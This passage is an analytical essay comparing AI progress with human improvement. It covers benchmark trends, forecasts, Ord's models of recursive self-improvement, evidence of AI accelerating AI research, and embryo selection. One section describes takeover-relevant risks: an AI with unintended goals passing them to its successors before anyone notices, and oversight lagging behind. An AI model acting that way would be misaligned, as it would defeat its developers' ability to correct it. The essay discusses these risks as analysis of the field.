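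Programs took longer to reach the top level in Go. Albert Zobrist wrote one in 1968 that could beat novices, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, made the same progress much faster. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, describes how it started from random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

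*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2021, reported that the best language model solved about 7% of a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. A computer science doctoral student who did not particularly like mathematics solved about 40%. By July 2026, a little over five years later, AI had achieved a perfect score at the olympiad.

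Computers took forty years, or about 1.4 human generations, to go from beginner to world champion at chess. Under the strong selection assumed earlier, half an IQ point per generation, the human average would have risen by 0.7 points in that time. Progress in contest mathematics took five years, too short a time for most of the next generation to be born. The comparison would hold even if any of these durations were wrong by a factor of two or three.

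The measure is biased because it applies only to fields where machines have already reached the top, which are probably the fields that suit them best. It could therefore wrongly suggest that machines will reach the top in every field. It is also better evidence of how fast machines improve than of how far they can go. Chess and Go programs kept improving long after they beat the champions, but a perfect score at the olympiad can't show whether AI will do the same in mathematics, because no contestant can score above 100%.

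### What forecasters expected

Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with what happened over 18 months and found that most had been too low, which suggests that AI progress did not merely look fast in hindsight. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

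In August 2025, Todd expected the top FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters expected. Most thought that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by then, and it did so in April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but their combined annual rate was already $100 billion by July. Progress was most surprising in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054.

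How accurate forecasts have been depends on which ones are counted. Epoch AI compared forecasts with results for 2025 alone and found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against the actual 40.7%, and fairly close on most other tests. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, and only one had come true. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among the failures. So forecasters were mostly too cautious about test scores, and some famous people were much too bold about what AI would do outside the tests. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

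### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own daily work, such as research and data analysis. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The best result came from two Claude models, which matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

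GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the index, but when graded on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The benchmarks hardly measure whatever separates the two models at real work.

METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

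AI systems have also improved quickly at some work outside mathematics and programming. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, including design and architecture, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. About a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, while no other model in the comparison exceeded 21.3%.

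The strongest evidence on the other side comes from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI and Google figures for the length of task their models complete with 80% success in the companies' own work. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, real work would run less than two years behind the benchmarks at one doubling every 131 days. But Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in its own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would suggest. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer and benchmark doubling times will be a poor guide to when AI can do a whole job, but five months of data from one company are too few to tell whether it will.

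## Whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap: Toby Ord's model

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. Now AI systems write much of the code for their successors, and companies can look for signs of Good's intelligence explosion in their own records. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord works out what kinds of growth could result when AI helps improve AI, and what each kind would require. He counts any use of AI to build better AI as recursive self-improvement, even if people still do almost all of the work. By that standard, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but it is not yet clear how fast it can go.

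### The basic equation

Many models of the loop start from

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how much a more able system speeds up its own improvement. If r is 0, ability doesn't affect the speed. If r is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast. The table shows four systems that all start with an ability of 1 and at first improve at a rate of 0.5 a year.

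| r | Growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.50 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 1/2 | quadratic | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2.00 | infinite | no value |

In the last row, ability doubles in one year, then again in six months, then in three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. On a graph, the curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Every r above 1 eventually leads to one, though with r = 1.001 it would be 2,000 years away. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. Something will presumably stop the growth earlier, but the equation could still describe a very large increase before then.

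### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have an equation for research that helps to estimate r. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology advances at the speed

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth that a given team can achieve by 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. A team of constant size therefore gets slower and slower, and technology has kept growing because the number of researchers has grown too.

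AI could supply researchers in a new way. Suppose that an AI system can do research as well as a person, and let A now stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. With an amount C of computing power, the number of AI researchers is L = C · A, since doubling the efficiency lets twice as many run on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δC^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

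If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, and this becomes the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates towards an asymptote if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%. With the two values swapped, r is 0.7, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19%.

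In this model, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord treats it as something of a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that produced better results.

### Growing faster than any exponential

With a power of A on the right-hand side, anything faster than exponential growth has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers. In general, if ability rises at a speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A), and the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

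t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

As long as f(A) stays positive, there is an asymptote exactly when this integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A log A grows faster than A. The solution for A log A is A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, ability reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. It eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

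Such an equation could hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each of them benefited slightly from the others' work, so that individual output rose with the logarithm of their number. This would take some luck, since even a little duplicated effort would stop the equation from holding. But the example shows that a rising growth rate is not enough to produce an asymptote. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would be roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²) after t months, and that function has no asymptote.

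### Generation time

The equations so far describe continuous improvement, but in practice improvement comes in rounds. An AI system helps to design its successor, which developers must train and test before it can use its greater ability to help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

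If all rounds take equally long, there can be no asymptote, however much each one achieves. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach an asymptote, the rounds have to get shorter, and quickly. Suppose that one round takes 6 months, the next 3, the next 1.5 and so on. Then

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

and infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. How much each round achieves hardly matters any more. Even if it adds only one point, ability passes every finite level before the year is over.

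If no round can take less than a week, the first five rounds take about 50 weeks in total, and every later round takes exactly one week. If each round raises ability by 10%, the initial pace of two rounds a year gives 21% annual growth, while the final pace of 52 rounds a year multiplies ability by 142 each year. The growth rate then stops rising, and ability continues to grow exponentially, though very fast.

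Even without an asymptote, the pace may not be manageable, because rounds can still shrink towards zero. Suppose each round takes 6 months divided by its number, so the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. Their total length has no upper limit, so there is no asymptote, but about 30 rounds fit into the first two years and about 270 million into the first ten.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it takes months to design a better pretraining process and decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. The quick loops alone would soon run out of things to improve. He considers it plausible that growth would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens generation times. Once they cannot get any shorter, growth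 would be exponential again but much faster, and it would finally level off near some ceiling.

The human generation time is about 28 years and can't fall much, because people have to grow up before they have children. Progress in one generation doesn't speed up the next, since cleverer parents don't have babies who mature sooner. In 28 years, an AI developer completes 56 rounds of improvement if each takes six months, and about 1,460 if each takes a week. Even a gain of 1% per round compounds to 75% after 56 rounds.

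### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect an explosion. He attacks the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he regards sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth so often slows down. A famous model of 1960 had the world's population growing hyperbolically and becoming infinite by 2026. (Ord's analysis gives one reason why that curve had to fail: human generations can't become ever shorter.)

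Thorstad finds very little evidence in two well-known defences of the intelligence explosion. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom assumed that the difficulty of making progress is inversely proportional to intelligence. In Ord's notation this makes r equal to 2 once the AI does most of the work, and with Bostrom's numbers intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom based the assumption on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which he treated as the result of roughly constant effort, although the effort actually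 grew enormously.

Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad on the main point. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of f(A), so no measurement over a limited period can establish that an explosion is under way or rule one out.

Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort. Thorstad adds that better researchers can't remove this problem, because it lies in the subject itself.

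That is right, but the model already includes this problem as β, and his own example suggests that β can be fairly small. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, growing by a factor of about three million. Research effort had to grow by a factor of 18 to keep this up, which in Jones's equation makes β only about a fifth of λ. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, there would have been far more researchers than were needed to make up for ideas getting harder to find. More transistors didn't produce more researchers in those years, but they might once AI can do research, though β may not be as small for AI software.

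Bottlenecks could also hold the loop back. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad's examples of slow parts include mining, building factories and generating power. Ord would call this a floor on generation time, and it is a strong argument against an asymptote but a weaker one against rapid progress. A six-month round cut to a tenth would take 18 days, and Ord points out that AI research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

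Physical limits will certainly end the growth at some point. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more densely makes chips overheat. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million brains. Today's chips may use that power much less efficiently than brains do, but physical limits alone don't hold AI anywhere near the ability of one clever person.

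Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponentially growing computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, the strength of programs has risen roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Ord replies that the Elo scale is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Either measure describes the same progress, and it's unclear which is more natural. The choice doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote, because a quantity becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does.

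This answers the objection about chess better than the general worry behind it. Thorstad can still ask why a system that scores higher on some scale should be proportionately better at AI research, and a change of scale doesn't settle that. Ord himself warns against reading too much into certain measures. If a system's error rate falls from 4% to 2% to 1% to zero, the average number of tasks between errors rises from 25 to 50 to 100 to infinity, but the system has only become fully reliable at those tasks. METR's time horizon is a similar measure, so it could become infinite without superintelligence.

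### Evidence that the loop is running

Until recently, most researchers thought fully automated AI research was a distant prospect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Respondents thought AI progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and that halving researchers' effort was among the changes that would have slowed it least. If they were right, adding many automated researchers without adding chips might achieve less than one would expect from their number.

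The best-known evidence against a large speed-up comes from Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article, gives the company's figures for September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but it worked more or less alone, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, on only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

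Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded much more impressed a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He may have been thinking of models newer than Argon. AI could also help a great deal without raising the overall pace, if its help merely offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than the company's formal assessment.

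Evidence from Anthropic counts against Thorstad, at least for the near future. A team from METR spent eleven weeks there and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

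The factor of two is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was partly making an advance that others had made earlier. Outsiders also can't check the case properly, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

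In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling can't show whether it will compound, because a company that permanently works twice as fast has had a single speed-up, and compounding requires the faster progress to cause another.

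AI also still seems weak at inventing new techniques, a part of research that matters a lot for the loop. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an experiment in which Epoch AI had recent models try to invent a new machine-learning technique. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper the models had never seen, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result based on comparison with a single paper, but it is consistent with the evidence from Google, where AI does most of the programming and people decide what to program.

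Nobody outside the companies knows whether their rounds of research are getting shorter, though knowing this would be more informative than knowing how much code AI writes. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report how long each round takes. A release schedule is a poor substitute because a company can release several models from one round or keep a model to itself for months.

### Overtaking without an explosion

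Machines could outpace human evolution without an intelligence explosion, so an r well below 1 would be enough. Chess programs overtook people in about forty years without designing their own successors, and even strong natural selection would have raised the human average by less than one IQ point in that time. Human evolution could win out only if machines got stuck at or below the human level, and Thorstad's objections don't show that they will.

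AI may also reach superintelligence without any further improvement in the models themselves. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and others. If a company could run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and that number grew tenfold each year, it would have 100 million copies after five years. *From AGI to ASI* argues that so many copies, sharing what they know and thinking much faster than people, would together amount to superintelligence. This is plausible for work that can be divided up, such as searching for new drugs. It is less convincing where quality counts, since a million average chess players working together would not find a world champion's moves.

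An intelligence explosion would mainly leave people less time to respond. Safety researchers, company boards and legislators work at human speed, and Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. People would also learn less from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems if each new model improved much more on the last. An AI with goals that its developers never intended could pass them on to all its successors before anyone noticed. At ten times the present pace of progress, a rival three months behind would be as far behind as one trailing by two and a half years today, which affects whether one party could come to dominate.

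According to 虎嗅网, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the US Congress at the end of November to freeze newly trained breakthrough models for 60 to 90 days before companies may use them to develop the next generation. This would set a minimum generation time, allowing only about four to six rounds a year even if training were instant. At 10% per round, ability would grow by 46% to 77% a year, compared with 142-fold if rounds were weekly. The rule would not limit how much a company could gain in a single round.

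## Faster routes to better human thinking: Go training and embryo selection

Human thinking can improve faster than natural selection allows. For most of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose much faster than any plausible selection could have raised them. So the argument that machines will leave people behind is wrong, taken literally, to assume that people can keep pace only through natural selection. It is still unclear whether faster routes are fast enough to keep pace with machines, and how far they go.

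### The Flynn effect

Psychologists call the rise in test scores the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Test publishers reset their tests every few decades so that the average score is 100. Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new version usually scored higher on the old one, because it compared them with earlier test-takers who had performed less well. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), he used such comparisons to estimate that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. Researchers later found similar gains in most industrial countries.

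Three points per decade is about 8.4 points per generation. If heritability is 0.5, the breeder's equation requires a selection differential of almost 17 points for that gain. Even if a state let only the higher-scoring half of its people have children, the differential would be only 12 points. Genetic change therefore can't explain the rise, and the Icelandic data suggest that it was slightly lowering scores. Most researchers credit a mixture of longer schooling, better nutrition, less childhood disease and smaller families, though they disagree about the proportions.

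It is less clear what rose. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. At three points per decade, the average person of 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, a score in the range psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Flynn considered that absurd. He thought modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward.

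In some countries the rise in IQ scores has stopped or reversed. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examined the test results of Norwegian conscripts. Scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers born in different years. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline can't have come from less able people having more children.

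A change in the environment can thus raise human performance many times faster than selection can. But a gain of 15 points took about fifty years, and a second one may not follow, because a country that already gives every child a decent diet and ten years of school can't make those improvements again.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Machines helped professional Go players improve within a few years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They examined whether play changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and after strong Go programs became available in 2017.

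To grade the moves they used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had made. The quality of the player's decision is

quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. The team looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because that is where players seem to learn most from AI.

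The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis compares players with themselves over time, so a wave of talented newcomers can't account for the rise. It has no control group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, so something else could in principle have caused the rise, but a coincidence would be remarkable after such a long flat stretch.

Play also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not already in the database. That move should come later as the database grows, because more openings have already been played. It did until 2016, then suddenly started coming earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves only about 0.1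 points worse.

These small improvements add up. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who loses 0.6 percentage points less on each move will be about 18 percentage points better off by move 60, in KataGo's estimate, against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Players presumably memorised some of the AI's openings, but they also learned something more general about the game. When the team removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest showed a similar improvement. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that never occurred before, so players can't rely on memorised answers, but moves 21 to 50 got better too. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line also improved. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the team added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's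 victory so that copying them would no longer count as novel.

Chess grandmasters have learned ideas taken from inside a program. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, represents each position as a long list of numbers, and an idea such as "this piece is badly placed" may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for these directions and kept the ones that another AI could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each idea, along with AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than before, although the teaching failed in at least one case. Four people are a tiny sample, and solving chosen positions is easier than winning games, but the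 study makes it plausible that experts can learn things from a machine that no human teacher knows.

Whether Go players narrowed the gap depends on which machine they are compared with. Shin and colleagues graded every year's moves with the same program, and the players got closer to that fixed standard. But the best programs were improving too. AlphaGo Zero soon became far stronger than the original AlphaGo. In January 2018 the Chinese company Tencent's program Fine Art let Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, start with two extra stones on the board, and still won. People have improved a great deal by human standards, but there's no sign that they are catching up with the best machines.

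*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The search showed that KataGo could overlook a threat to a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a program of this kind without a computer's help during play. A weaker player can therefore sometimes beat a much stronger one by exploiting a blind spot. This slightly weakens the inference from greater ability to greater power, although in this case it took another machine to find the blind spot.

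### Choosing among embryos

Unlike training, which changes what people know, embryo selection is meant to change the genes they start with, without waiting for natural selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect eggs from a woman, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory can then take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and compute a polygenic score, as geneticists did for ancient skeletons. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score, and doctors transfer it to the womb without editing its genes.

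The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = E(n) · r · σ / √2

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between the score and the trait is r, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The formula divides by √2 because the embryos are siblings. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, and siblings' scores have only half the variance of unrelated people's scores.

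Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score explains a tenth of the variance in IQ. Then r is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and

gain = 1.54 × 0.32 × 15 / 1.41 ≈ 5 IQ points

The table gives the result for other cases.

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

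Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a moderately large one. A more accurate genetic score helps more, but it must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

The formula also reconciles two well-known estimates, which differ because one assumes a perfect score and the other uses a score available in 2019. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, a result described in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. They assumed, as in the bottom row of the table, that IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the score detects these differences perfectly. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*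 (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score, which explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. In simulations of embryos from 500 couples, choosing the best of ten added about 3 points and the best of five about 2.5, slightly less than in the top row.

Even the smaller estimate is optimistic in some respects. The median IVF cycle yields five usable embryos, not ten, and the number falls with the mother's age. Some embryos are lost in freezing or fail to implant, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, included these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, a gain of about 3 points fell to between 0.4 and 0.7.

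Scores also predict less accurately within families. A score derived from unrelated people partly reflects ancestry and home environment, which siblings share. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on a genetics blog, assumes that common variants explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ between siblings. Selecting from ten embryos would then raise IQ by about 6 points at most. For comparison, the essay gives 8 points as the typical difference between one person's results on two tests a month apart.

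A particular family also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues consider a couple of average intelligence who choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is about 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would still be below average. The team also tested scores for height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Selecting for one trait can also affect others, since the variants that favour higher IQ overlap with those that raise the risk of anorexia and autism.

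### What companies offer and what regulators say

Parents in the United States can already buy this service. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three companies that sell it. Orchid Health estimates only the risk of disease, Herasight also predicts IQ, height and longevity, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. Screening costs up to $50,000, on top of IVF. Together the companies have scored thousands of embryos, from which dozens or possibly hundreds of children have been born. MDLinx's *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* notes that parents in Britain may not select embryos for IQ, even though the country's public biobank supplied the data for one American company's predictions.

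In September 2026 Nucleus published a model that uses about 7 million gene variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a headline figure of 14.3 IQ points for ten embryos. That is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, but hardly any couple would otherwise have picked the lowest. By the company's method, the highest-scoring embryo has an advantage of 7.2 points over an average one. The formula gives almost exactly the same result using Nucleus's figure of 19% for the explained variance.

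That figure is harder to judge. The company tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in Britain, which is the right kind of test, but 19% is more than the 14% that the essay treats as a ceiling. The difference could come from rarer variants or from a correction for unreliable intelligence tests, or the company could be overestimating its accuracy. Outsiders can't easily check, because there is no agreed standard of accuracy for embryo selection and hardly anything forces companies to disclose which studies they rely on (Live Science, 2026). The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because the formula takes the square root of these figures, which gives a gain of 7 points instead of 6.

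Professional bodies are much more sceptical than the companies. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Stein that the scores were "not yet ready for prime time", especially for traits as complicated as IQ. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening because there is not enough evidence that it is safe and effective. It also considers selection for intelligence to be outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Radar Digital reports that in September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, ruled that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus intends to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening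 ad claims* (2026). The oldest children born after such screening are still too young to show whether it worked.

### Too slow even if it works

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and embryo selection raises each selected child's IQ by 5 points. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, it is unlikely that more than about a tenth of the American population would ever go through IVF for it. If a tenth did, the next generation's average would rise by half a point, the same as in the earlier example of strong natural selection. If every couple did it, the average would rise by 5 points per generation, slower than the Flynn effect at its height.

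The number of exceptional people may matter more than the average, though, because scientific progress depends heavily on a few of them. Raising the whole population's IQ by 5 points would nearly triple the number of people above 145, which could greatly speed up research. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expect embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, according to the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

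Time is the larger problem, because even the 24-point gain in the corner of the table would take about two decades to arrive. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 18 in 2045 and might start a research career in the 2050s. Hawking's estimate that genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show a benefit was, if anything, too short. By comparison, AI mastered contest mathematics in about five years.

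Iterated embryo selection would remove part of this delay. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn some of their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round might take six months or less, like the rounds of AI development in the examples above. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 points. This figure is very speculative, because nobody knows whether scores that predict small differences between living people still work so far outside the normal range. Scientists also can't yet reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the technique more than ten years away, possibly several decades. The children would still need to grow up before they could help to improve the method.

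People with enhanced intelligence might also use their abilities to build better AI. Enhancement would then narrow the gap only if it improved people more than it improved the AI they build. MIRI, a research institute in California that works on the dangers of advanced AI, could not decide whether much more intelligent people would make AI safer or only make it arrive sooner.

### Implants and AI tools

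Brain-computer interfaces avoid the wait for children to grow up, because surgeons can implant electrodes in adults. So far they mostly restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford described a woman with a paralysing disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes in her brain picked up her attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into text at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. That was a great advance for her, but it was still slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words per minute.

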